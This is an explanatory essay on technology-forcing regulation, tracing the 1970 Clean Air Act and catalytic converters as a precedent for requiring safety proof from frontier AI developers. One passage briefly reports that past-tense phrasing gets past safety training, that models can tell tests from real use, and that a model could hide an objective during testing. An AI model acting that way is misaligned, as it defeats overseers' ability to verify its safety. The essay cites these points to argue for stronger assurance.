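# Technology-forcing regulation as a precedent for requiring AI safety assurance beyond current science

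## What technology-forcing rules are, and the argument for applying one to AI

A technology-forcing rule requires performance that no firm can achieve with the technology available when the government writes the rule. The government sets a result and a deadline, and relies on the deadline to make firms develop the technology they need. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants of new cars by 90 per cent within about five years, when no car on sale came close to that standard. American regulators have also used the approach for crash protection and electric vehicles. Since 2023, several AI researchers have proposed a similar rule that would require AI developers to show that their most capable systems are safe before releasing them, although nobody yet knows how to show this.

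Writers disagree about how far a technology-forcing rule may go beyond existing technology. *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), by an expert committee of the National Research Council, reserves the term for limits that firms can meet with technology that has been shown to be feasible in an experiment or a pilot but is not yet ready for wide commercial use. Gerard and Lave's *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007) requires only that existing technology cannot meet the standard. It also gives such rules a purpose, to make producers bear costs that their products impose on other people. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN climate panel, gives the mild example of a government that sets an efficiency requirement for refrigerators slightly beyond what is feasible today and announces that it will take effect some years later. An AI rule that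 demanded something nobody has managed even in a laboratory would count as technology forcing under Gerard and Lave's definition, but not under the Council's.

The opposite is a technology-following rule, which requires only what existing devices have been shown to achieve. California began with this approach, according to *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009). In the early 1960s, the state would not require exhaust controls on new cars until its regulators had certified two working devices at a reasonable cost. It required two to avoid giving the first inventor a monopoly. This gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about their progress, since admitting to a working device could bring the requirement closer.

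A rule can be a performance standard, which sets a measured result and leaves the method to the firm, or a design standard, which prescribes the method. For a power plant, a limit in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour is a performance standard, and an order to install a particular carbon-capture process is a design standard. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out that either can be technology-forcing, because a regulator can also order firms to perfect a specific device that is still unfinished. In practice, the two are hard to distinguish when only one prototype looks capable of meeting the limit. Lee and colleagues add that before trying either, a regulator needs enough knowledge of the technical path and a fair estimate of the industry's capacity to innovate. A regulator who misjudges these may force a technology that costs too much or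 does not work.

### Why firms may not do the work unprompted

The usual case for such rules starts from the fact that the buyer pays for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. A driver who buys a cleaner car pays the whole extra cost but breathes almost the same air as before, because the benefit is spread across the city. Phil Myers, an engineering professor who led the Society of Automotive Engineers in 1970–71, told his colleagues that an individual buyer would not voluntarily pay extra for emission control, whatever society needed. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Equitable Growth, 2016), by the historian of technology Ann Johnson, quotes Myers to support the view that carmakers would probably not have tackled exhaust emissions without regulation.

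Markets sometimes reward safety, but not dependably, even when it protects the buyer. The law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) gives two contrasting examples in *Catalytic Regulation*. Ford offered seat belts for a $9 surcharge in 1956, but the campaign gave it no competitive edge, and Henry Ford II reportedly complained that Robert McNamara, the executive behind it, "is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959, let its competitors copy it, and built one of the strongest brands in the industry on its reputation for safety.

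The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, compares many potential harms from AI to pollution, because society may bear them instead of the developer. It also says that firms tend to underinvest in prevention when the damage comes long after the decision that caused it. It notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, so its argument rests on economic theory and evidence from other industries. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), adds that a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that some people in the industry said the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

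Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies running chatbots. The agencies pay when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, while the supplier earns only access fees. The supplier's safety work helps every customer, but the supplier recovers only part of that value when bargaining over fees, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The competing agencies, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. In the model, a legal minimum raises safety investment, although a strict one cuts profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. The result covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of proposals to require proof of safety before release.

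AI companies still do plenty of safety research, but the incentives seem to affect which kind. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 31 on making better use of human feedback in training, a technique that also makes a chatbot more helpful and so easier to sell. They found only two on "safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in a certain way, and they did not expect companies to become much more interested in it. The count misses unpublished work and is now more than two years old.

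Figures for the share of computing power used for safety are scarcer, and the two given here don't show how much would be enough. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). OpenAI once promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured, but according to Arbel, the team got 1 or 2 per cent.

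### Safety assurance and the assurance gap

Safety assurance means evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system will not cause specified serious harm. A developer who offers it must state which harm it covers and how much confidence is justified. Engineers in several older industries do this in a document called a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024) adapts the method to AI and counts six British industries that use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes grading the confidence with "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how far to rely on an auditor's conclusion and which errors the auditor cannot rule out.

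AI is a hard case because modern models are trained rather than written line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, but nobody can explain in detail how the resulting model works. Developers therefore rely mostly on testing its behaviour. They give the model tasks and questions, record what it does, and ask specialists to try to provoke harmful responses, an exercise called red-teaming.

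Such tests are good at finding a dangerous ability that a model displays, but much weaker at showing that a danger is absent. Testers can try only a fraction of the possible inputs, and small changes can matter. Researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Some models can also tell a test from real use. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that more testing of the same sort cannot distinguish a model that hides an objective during tests from one that never had it, because both leave the same record. Studying the model's internal workings might, but they judge those methods too immature to close the gap alone.

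The assurance gap is the difference between the confidence that people want in an AI system's safety and the confidence that present methods can justify. Bengio and colleagues write that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A wide gap does not mean that a system is dangerous, since a model could be perfectly safe even if no one can show it. The gap also varies with the claim being made. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on demographic bias.

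### The argument for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the central proposal to a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023. The *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) argues that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants do. Russell granted that "safe" was still too general and ill-defined to serve as a legal requirement. He therefore proposed requiring, at a minimum, proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information relevant to national security and defaming real people. A system that did any of these things would be taken off the market, and its provider could possibly be fined. Russell considered these conditions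 necessary for safety but not sufficient.

Then comes the sentence that connects the proposal with technology forcing. An "important side-effect" of such rules, Russell wrote, would be to ensure that developers do further research on making AI predictable and controllable. Russell did not use the term technology forcing, mentioned no car regulation, and gave no evidence for the prediction. Joined to the history of the car rules, which supplies some, the argument runs as follows:

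1. Nobody can now demonstrate that a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, will not cause specified serious harm.
2. The companies that build these models have the money and the talent to find out how.
3. A binding demand would make them do so, where their ordinary incentives do not.
4. Industries that faced similar demands in the past called them impossible and then met them.

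Therefore governments should require the demonstration before release, even though no developer can supply it today.

The assurance gap supports the first premise. For the second, supporters can point to the developers' resources. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and note that outside researchers often lack the computing power and access to study such models properly. If anyone can close the gap soon, it is most likely the developers.

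History supports the prediction that a binding demand would work. Miller and Solomon, who both worked for an association of state air-quality agencies in the north-eastern United States, give an example from California. American carmakers attacked the state's ultra-low-emission standard, part of a programme that dates from 1990, as unrealistically expensive. In January 1995 Honda announced a petrol engine that would meet the standard at a reasonable cost. A Ford spokesperson promptly replied that probably all manufacturers already had some vehicles that met it. Honda remarked that the tone had shifted from "This can't be done" to "anybody can do that."

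Other advocates make different demands. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, recorded by openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris pointed out that nobody can predict what the next, larger generation of systems will be able to do. Rather than a blanket ban, Harris wanted a limit that would hold "until we can" and would push companies to make fundamental advances in the science of AI. Russell treated such advances as a by-product, but they are much of the purpose of Harris's proposal. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers present evidence, short of proof, that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. This evidence could include organisational matters such as information security and emergency planning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers might compete to produce the most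 convincing safety case and improve their techniques as they did so.

Arbel agrees with the diagnosis but doubts that a mandate is the right remedy. "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI," Arbel writes, and proposes tax credits, government purchasing and prizes to get one invented. Arbel prefers these incentives partly because mandates had little political support in the United States in 2026, and partly because legislators do not yet know what a good mandate would contain. On this view, the research has to come before the rule, whereas a technology-forcing rule sets the requirement first.

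### Forcing performance and forcing proof

An exhaust limit comes with a way of checking whether a car meets it. In the procedure the National Research Council describes, a manufacturer establishes how its emission controls deteriorate with age, runs a prototype through a standard driving test, and compares the emissions with the limit. Federal limits had applied since the 1968 model year, so regulators could measure the pollutants well before any production car could remove nine-tenths of them. Requiring that reduction was a way of forcing performance, because manufacturers lacked only a device that could achieve it, and the test would show when they had one.

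Requiring a developer to show that a model has no hidden objective is a different kind of demand, because there is no reliable test for one yet. A company could build a safe model and be unable to prove it to the regulator, or build a dangerous one that passes a weak test without anyone noticing. The rule therefore has to force proof, meaning that it has to lead to the knowledge needed to tell these two cases apart.

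The car rules also produced some knowledge. The 1970 Act let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency suspend the standards for a year if carmakers could not meet them, and Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* recounts how the agency spent 1972 to 1975 assessing technologies and holding hearings to decide whether to do so. The agency was investigating whether firms could reach the limit, however, and not how to tell whether a car had reached it. Some demands on AI, such as a cap on errors in an agreed test, also come with a known way to check compliance. Proving that a model will never copy itself onto other computers would require a new method. The car cases are therefore a precedent for demanding such proof only if a deadline can produce a method of proof as well as a device.

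## 1960s to 1970: Congress sets emission limits that no car could meet

California's two-device rule of the early 1960s gave carmakers little reason to develop emission controls, since a company that developed none could go on selling cars as before. An independent inventor could take a device to the regulators, but one device was not enough for the state to require controls, and carmakers had little reason to buy it until the state did so. If every carmaker held back, the state might never require controls at all.

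The approach did protect people from having to buy equipment that did not exist or did not work. California was still using it for older cars in 1970. Greco (1971) reports in *The Clean Air Amendments of 1970* that the state had approved a first exhaust device, costing about $50 a car, for cars built between 1955 and 1965, and would make it compulsory once it was available in bulk.

Federal law worked on much the same principle. Under acts of 1965 and 1967, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare set limits for new cars at levels that were already technologically feasible. Its secretary testified in 1967 that the state of the art had tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, quoted the remark in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about the law that replaced this system.

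### The 1969 antitrust suit

A technology-following rule is especially weak if companies agree not to compete. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had made such an agreement. According to Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*, it also listed seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators without suing them, and alleged delays going back to 1953. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, a 1969 ruling that the Supreme Court affirmed in 1970, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in the research, manufacture and installation of emission controls, and in the purchase of patents on them from outsiders.

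The allegation never went to trial. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, and the parties settled after eight months of negotiation. Local and state governments tried to block the settlement or add an admission of liability, which would have helped them claim damages. The companies refused to admit anything, and the court entered the decree on 29 October 1969. The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed the terms, but the carmakers still had to notify the Justice Department of certain agreements, such as those to share future patents or restrict publicity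 about research.

The suit is weak evidence that anyone suppressed a device that worked. Private plaintiffs who sued later relied on a 1955 agreement to share patents and on other, rather vague acts of delay. According to the ruling in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, they conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. Sharing patents can also spread a good device quickly, and *Time* pointed out that the government had encouraged carmakers to work together on pollution. But a company gains little advantage from inventing something if its rivals can use it too.

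Congress had its own reason to distrust the industry. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recalled in an interview for *The Making of the Clean Air Act* (Daniels, Follett and Davis, 2020) that carmakers had promised Senator Edmund Muskie, who chaired the subcommittee on air and water pollution, that they would comply voluntarily. Muskie came to believe that they had lied.

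### The limits and where they came from

President Nixon signed the Clean Air Act Amendments, *Public Law 91-604* (1970), on 31 December 1970. Congress wrote the main reductions for new cars into section 202(b) instead of leaving them to an agency. From the 1975 model year, emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (largely unburned fuel) had to be at least 90 per cent below what the 1970 standards allowed. From the 1976 model year, nitrogen oxides had to be at least 90 per cent below the average that the EPA measured from 1971 cars with no nitrogen oxide limit. For other vehicle standards, the EPA had to consider cost and allow enough time to develop the technology, but neither requirement applied to the dates in section 202(b).

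In June 1971 the EPA translated the first two reductions into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The nitrogen oxide limit came to 0.4 grams per mile. Greco reproduces estimates placed in the Congressional Record in September 1970, which show the new limits beside those the health department had already proposed. These estimates differ slightly from the EPA's figures, probably because officials were still revising the test.

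| Grams per mile, as estimated in September 1970 | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars before 1968, without controls | 14.6 | 116.3 | 4.0 |
| 1970 standard | 2.9 | 37.0 | none |
| Health department's proposal for 1975 | 0.5 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| Health department's proposal for 1980 | 0.25 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| 90 per cent cut under the 1970 Act | 0.29 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

The size of the cut came mainly from health goals. In June 1970 the health department concluded that carbon monoxide should not exceed 9 parts per million over eight hours, while Chicago had recorded 44. For nitrogen dioxide the safe level was 0.10 parts per million, and Los Angeles had recorded 0.69. Reaching the safe levels meant cutting these concentrations by about 80 and 86 per cent while the number of cars was growing. A 90 per cent cut per car roughly fits these figures, although this is a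 rough check and not the Senate committee's derivation. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from MECA, the trade body for makers of emission controls, also describes the cuts as an estimate of what healthy air required.

Engineering feasibility may have influenced Congress's limits indirectly. Existing law tied the health department's limits to feasibility, and the department had proposed almost the same limits for 1980, which suggests that officials thought ten years might be enough to meet them. Congress brought the date forward to 1975. The Act allowed about 40 per cent less hydrocarbon and two-thirds less carbon monoxide than the department had planned for that year.

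The date was a political choice. Daniels and colleagues credit it chiefly to Senator Thomas Eagleton, who thought an open-ended goal would drift into the 1990s and accepted that Congress might have to amend the law within a few years. Howard Baker, the leading Republican on the bill, wanted what he called an "arbitrary date" so that companies could not lobby officials for extensions. The date left manufacturers less than two years to settle a basic design, because production of 1975 models would normally start in autumn 1974 and the D.C. Circuit put the lead time for a new model at about two years. Engineers could still refine the design while the factories prepared.

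Under the new law, manufacturers could not sell a new car without a certificate that it met the standards, and cars had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. Each violation could cost a manufacturer up to $10,000 per car. Witnesses told the Senate that General Motors took in about $24 billion a year, so the maximum penalty on 2.4 million cars would have equaled its annual revenue. The previous maximum was $1,000, and Greco found that the health department had never imposed it, even though in some cases up to 80 per cent of the cars it tested on the road failed.

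### The one-year suspension

Congress also provided what Baker called a "realistic escape hatch". A manufacturer could ask the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year, applying from January 1972, or the 1976 limit, applying from January 1973. The agency had to hold a public hearing and decide within 60 days. It could agree only if all four of these conditions held:

1. The suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare.
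2. The manufacturer had made all good-faith efforts to meet the standards.
3. The manufacturer had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough to comply in time.
4. Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information had indicated that the technology was available.

The Academy, an independent scientific body that advises the government, was to study whether the limits were feasible and report every six months from July 1971. The EPA could order companies to supply information and run tests for the study. If the agency suspended the limits, it had to set interim ones as strict as available technology allowed, taking cost into account.

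These terms reversed the burden of proof. In California, regulators had to find working devices before they could require anything, so carmakers could protect themselves by disclosing nothing. Under the 1970 Act, a company with no working device to show still faced the deadline. But it could gain a year by persuading the EPA that meeting the deadline was impossible, which gave it a reason to report failure. The good-faith condition and the Academy's study helped guard against this. As Greco points out, the EPA also had to consider technology from any engineering firm, not just the carmakers' own.

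The Nixon administration, through its health secretary, Elliot Richardson, asked the House and Senate negotiators to make the 1975 deadline a "hopeful target" and let the EPA grant unlimited one-year extensions. House negotiators made a similar proposal. Muskie refused and, according to Leon Billings, the subcommittee's staff director, was ready to let the bill die. Under the final law, only Congress could extend the deadline by more than one year.

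### Disagreement over feasibility

Muskie argued that Congress should decide what limits health required and leave technological judgements aside, because earlier feasibility tests had produced inadequate standards. He had a reference to technical feasibility removed from a December 1969 draft. Baker was more confident about the engineering. When Billings seemed to doubt in a closed session that forcing technology was practical, Baker replied that it was.

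The subcommittee held no hearings specifically on whether carmakers could meet the 1975 limits. It concluded from other evidence that they could, and critics attacked it for this. Robert Griffin of Michigan, the only senator to oppose the provision in the floor debate, called it "economic roulette" with millions of jobs. Muskie answered that the committee would rather play Russian roulette with the carmakers than with people trapped in polluted cities. The bill still passed the Senate unanimously.

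Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, warned that the bill could halt car production and called it "a threat to the entire American economy". The manufacturers' association testified that the required levels were impossible to meet and that companies would have to shut down. Both statements come from the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, part of an advocacy site that collects business warnings about regulation and shortens the quotations.

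At least one person in the industry was more optimistic in private. Thomas Jorling, the subcommittee's Republican counsel, told Daniels and colleagues that he met a General Motors technical employee in the restroom during a tense session. The man reportedly said the company could build whatever Congress told it to, including a clean car. Jorling also remembered anonymous envelopes of internal documents that contradicted the companies' public positions. He was recalling these events decades later, and the employee's confidence doesn't show that GM had a finished design. But Jorling's account helps explain why the senators discounted what the companies told them.

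### What engineers knew about catalysts

In a catalytic converter, a metal such as platinum helps hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in the exhaust react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. Nitrogen oxides need a reaction that removes oxygen, which made it harder to control all three pollutants together.

Carmakers were studying such devices before Congress acted. The 1982 judgment lists technical reports that the industry's committees had prepared or exchanged in 1968, including an eight-page Toyota report on catalytic converters and a seven-page Ford report on ceramic reactors for the exhaust manifold. The titles don't show how well the devices worked.

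Students at Wayne State University in Detroit provided better evidence when they won a "clean air" car race from Massachusetts to California in 1970. Greco describes their entry as a modified Ford with two platinum catalytic mufflers for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide and two more for nitrogen oxides. It ran on lead-free petrol, and its emissions were well below the 1975 limits. The result was in the record of the Senate hearings, so Congress had some evidence that a car could meet the limits.

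A single car that had crossed the country was still far from one that manufacturers could sell. The law required 50,000 miles of compliance, and ordinary petrol contained about 2.4 grams of lead per gallon, which damaged emission controls. Congress addressed the fuel problem by letting the EPA restrict additives that interfered with the controls. Durability was harder to achieve. In 1972 the EPA examined data from about 500 test cars, and the D.C. Circuit noted that only one had met both 1975 limits and that none had been driven 50,000 miles.

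Besides setting the deadline, Congress authorised $350 million over three years for research on fuels and low-emission vehicles, and offered to buy certified clean vehicles for government use at up to twice the price of the models they replaced. It did not rely on catalysts. One alternative was the Wankel engine, which uses a rotor instead of pistons. General Motors bought rights to it for $50 million in November 1970, when researchers at the University of Michigan thought the engine was already "very close" to the 1975 limits with fairly simple controls.

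The 1970 limits were well beyond what any car on sale could achieve, but within what engineers had demonstrated. They fit even the National Research Council's narrow definition of technology forcing, which requires that the technology has already worked in an experiment or pilot. Carmakers had to turn a promising prototype into a durable product that they could build by the million. Nobody has yet produced even a prototype of the proof that Russell's proposal would require for a frontier model, so the Act is a precedent for a smaller step than the one he proposes.

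## 1971 to 1981: the catalytic converter arrives and the deadlines slip

The Wayne State students had shown with their Ford that platinum catalysts could clean one car's exhaust on one journey. Carmakers now needed catalysts that would last 50,000 miles in about ten million new cars a year, running on a fuel that most filling stations did not yet sell. Most new American cars had a catalytic converter by the 1975 model year, the first that the Act's limits covered. But the government postponed all three limits, and cars did not have to meet the original limit for hydrocarbons until 1980 or the one for carbon monoxide until 1981.

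### How a converter cleans exhaust

A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. In an oxidation converter, hot exhaust flows over a thin layer of platinum, often mixed with palladium. The metal coats ceramic pellets or the walls of a ceramic honeycomb, so that as much gas as possible touches it. There, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel combine with oxygen:

2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

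hydrocarbons + O₂ → CO₂ + H₂O

The reactions need spare oxygen, so many early systems pumped extra air into the exhaust.

Leaded petrol ruins catalytic converters, so the lead eventually had to be removed. Refiners added it to stop engines knocking, but it leaves the engine with the exhaust, sticks to the converter's platinum and keeps the gases from reaching the metal. Carmakers knew this early. Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979), a history of the converter for the US transport department, cites a 1957 paper by an industry research group. The group considered oxidation catalysts the most promising treatment for hydrocarbons, but thought inventing a lead-resistant catalyst was more practical than taking the lead out of petrol.

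Nitrogen oxides form when the heat of combustion, above about 1,600°C, makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine, and a converter has to pull the oxygen off again:

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

An oxidation converter works well when the exhaust contains plenty of oxygen, but the carbon monoxide then reacts with the oxygen instead of the nitrogen oxide, most of which survives. Engineers could cool the combustion by feeding some exhaust back into the engine, but that reduced engine power, and as Equitable Growth's historian Ann Johnson explains, cooler combustion risked leaving more fuel unburned. A decade of work to reduce hydrocarbons had raised combustion temperatures.

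### The evidence in 1972

Volvo was the first to ask the EPA for the one-year suspension, on 13 March 1972. International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed within a month. The agency held hearings from 10 to 27 April and used subpoenas to get data from eight more vehicle manufacturers and from the firms that made catalysts and similar devices. The vehicle manufacturers had run 384 test vehicles and the device makers another 116. Only Chrysler's car number 333 met both limits, and it would have failed if the EPA had not left out some high readings that it blamed on engine faults. Only a few test cars had reached even 20,000 miles, and none had reached the required 50,000.

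The EPA therefore had to forecast. Its engineers started from the reading at 4,000 miles, by which time a new engine has settled down, and multiplied it by a deterioration factor, the ratio of emissions at 50,000 miles to emissions at 4,000:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

They also adjusted for the small amount of lead they expected in 1975 petrol, for the difference between prototypes and production cars, and for one converter replacement during the 50,000 miles.

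An illustrative calculation, which leaves out those adjustments, shows how much depended on the factor. Suppose a car emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, against the limit of 0.41:

- With a factor of 0.80, the forecast is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 grams, and the car passes.
- With a factor of 2.5, the forecast is 0.30 × 2.5 = 0.75 grams, almost twice the limit.

Both deterioration factors come from the real dispute. The EPA calculated an average of 0.80 for Ford's cars, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. The D.C. Circuit complained that the agency had never explained why there should be no deterioration. Chrysler's car 333 emitted 0.27 grams at 4,000 miles after the adjustment for lead. The EPA applied a factor of 0.67 to it, but any factor above about 1.5 would have put the car over the limit.

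General Motors' emissions were harder to forecast, because the company had concentrated on cheaper base-metal catalysts and had done little testing of the platinum type the EPA thought best. The agency took the emissions of a General Motors car with no converter and calculated how much a converter from Engelhard, a precious-metals company, would remove. Its data on that converter came mostly from Fords. The forecast for the three largest carmakers thus depended on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

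The Academy had reported in January 1972 that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". It added that the larger manufacturers might still succeed if the rules let them replace the catalyst, average emissions across the cars they produced, and count on petrol with very little lead. Ruckelshaus, the EPA's head, emphasised the second finding and refused the suspension on 12 May 1972. *Engineering the Environment* (Lee, 2013), a study of the agency's first decade, reports that information from the catalyst suppliers had convinced him that the carmakers were neither trying their hardest nor disclosing their latest results.

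### What the hearings brought to light

Vinsel argues that because the 1969 antitrust decree stopped carmakers from sharing research, nobody knew how far the technology had come until the EPA held hearings and made its assessments. The agency could compare failures across companies that each knew only their own.

According to Lee, EPA engineers in Ann Arbor, near Detroit, also collected each firm's test data, tried to work out the cause of each failure, and passed promising solutions from one carmaker to another. In several of Ford's tests, for example, the ceramic core slid out of its metal can. The EPA recommended better mountings, in particular the clamshell type that Chrysler was already using.

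The hearings also let suppliers contradict their customers. Engelhard said in 1972 that it had run a converter for 25,000 miles within the 1975 limits and saw no reason it could not last 50,000. Ford, which was developing the device with Engelhard, objected that the test had used lead-free petrol and ash-free oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. Later that year Engelhard announced a full 50,000-mile run, and Ford replied that it had not followed the official driving cycle. Engelhard told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped it as a supplier to punish it for speaking out. Chrysler said it had changed suppliers for economic reasons. Engelhard wanted to sell catalysts and Chrysler wanted a delay, so neither was a neutral witness, but the EPA could question both. In 1973 the EPA also obtained the minutes of Chrysler's internal emissions committee.

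The EPA learned how close each firm was to meeting the standard and why its devices broke. There was an established way to measure exhaust, but the agency and the Academy still used deterioration factors that differed threefold. A regulator judging whether a frontier model is safe would have the same trouble with forecasts and would also lack an agreed final test to settle them.

### The suspension of April 1973

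Four manufacturers sued, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA, mainly because the agency had not shown that its forecast was reliable. By the time new hearings began on 12 March, the evidence had improved considerably. Ruckelshaus's second decision, dated 11 April and reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), reports that six General Motors cars had completed 50,000 miles. Three met the 1975 limits and two more almost did. Ernest Starkman of General Motors testified, "We are on a very steep learning curve." Ruckelshaus concluded that models accounting for 66 per cent of sales would almost certainly qualify.

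He granted the suspension anyway, chiefly because of manufacturing. Factories would have to produce more than ten million catalysts in the first year, and neither the car industry nor the catalyst industry had made anything like them in bulk. Carmakers normally tried a new component on part of their range first, but this time they had committed money to plants and tooling while engineers were still changing the design. In a 1972 statement to Congress, quoted in the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Quotes*, Starkman had said that fitting converters to every 1975 model could conceivably stop all of the company's production.

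Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted such warnings if they had come only from carmakers, who wanted the delay. But Walker Manufacturing, which made catalyst containers, gave the same warning in the strongest terms, and the chemical company W. R. Grace gave a milder one, even though both stood to lose sales from a postponement. Corning, the glass and ceramics company, and Engelhard were more confident about their own capacity but did not deny that the process as a whole might run into trouble.

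He decided to phase converters in. For 1975 models sold outside California, he set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, which he thought most models could meet without a converter. For California, with about a tenth of national sales, the limits were 0.9 and 9 grams, strict enough to require converters on every ordinary passenger car. Each manufacturer would therefore gain experience mass-producing converters before the original limits took effect a year later. In July the EPA also suspended the 1976 limit for nitrogen oxides.

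The industry was still dissatisfied. According to Time, General Motors' chairman said he was "dismayed", and Henry Ford II promised to seek administrative, legislative and legal ways to soften both the interim and the final limits.

### Honda's engine

Honda already had a car that met the original 1975 limits without a converter. Dexter reports that the EPA certified its four-cylinder engine to those limits in December 1972. The engine fed a fuel-rich mixture to the top of the cylinder, where it lit easily, and a much leaner one below. The fuel burned more completely, leaving less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon in the exhaust. Ford and Chrysler both took out licences to make the engine, which weakened their argument in Washington that the limits were unreasonable.

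Honda's success disproved the claim that nobody could meet the 1975 limits, but it left open whether the whole industry could do so on time. Ruckelshaus accepted that stratified-charge engines like Honda's, rotary engines and light diesels could all comply, but found that manufacturers could switch only a fraction of the 1975 fleet to them. Dexter thought Honda's engine could not meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limit without extra equipment that might spoil its efficiency.

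### Suppliers, unleaded petrol and the 1975 models

Dexter gives most of the credit for the core technology to the catalyst suppliers, despite heavy spending by Ford and General Motors. The suppliers had a large market to win and no other car parts business to put at risk. Engelhard supplied catalysts to Ford, General Motors and six foreign carmakers, and Universal Oil Products supplied Chrysler. Corning developed a ceramic honeycomb that could carry the catalyst metal and survive the heat.

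Catalytic converters needed almost lead-free petrol, which neither the carmakers nor their suppliers could provide, so the government had to regulate the oil industry as well. On 27 December 1972 the EPA issued a rule requiring petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon to be generally available by 1 July 1974, shortly before the 1975 models went on sale. The limit was contentious because unleaded petrol picks up lead on its way from the refinery to the pump. Texaco doubted that it could deliver petrol with less than 0.07 grams, while Amoco thought that a maximum of 0.07 would give average levels of only 0.02 to 0.03.

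When the 1975 models appeared, General Motors had put converters on all its cars, Chrysler on 75 per cent, Ford on 70 per cent and American Motors on a third. Ruckelshaus had thought the interim limits would require far fewer. General Motors even fitted converters to small cars that could have passed without them, largely to save fuel. To meet earlier limits, engineers had adjusted the spark timing and fuel mixture in ways that wasted petrol. A converter cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, so they could tune the engine for efficiency again. General Motors needed the improvement because its 1974 cars had the worst fuel economy of any American manufacturer's.

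In 1972 the Academy expected stalling and hesitation, especially after a cold start, and a fuel penalty of up to 12 per cent from recirculating exhaust gas. But a 1975 statement in the Congressional Record called catalysts "a boon" and said that the fuel savings more than covered their cost. Those savings were relative to cars that already used more fuel because of earlier emission controls, so they do not show that cleaner air cost nothing.

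Forecasts of the price also came down. In January 1972 the Academy estimated that a 1975 control system would cost $214 more than the system on the previous models. By February 1973 it had lowered its estimate to $160, including $57 for the catalyst. Chrysler warned in a full-page newspaper advertisement that year that owning and driving a car could cost $1,300 more over five years, including fuel and maintenance. According to Dexter, the converter added about $110 to the price of a 1975 car, although those cars had to meet only the interim limits.

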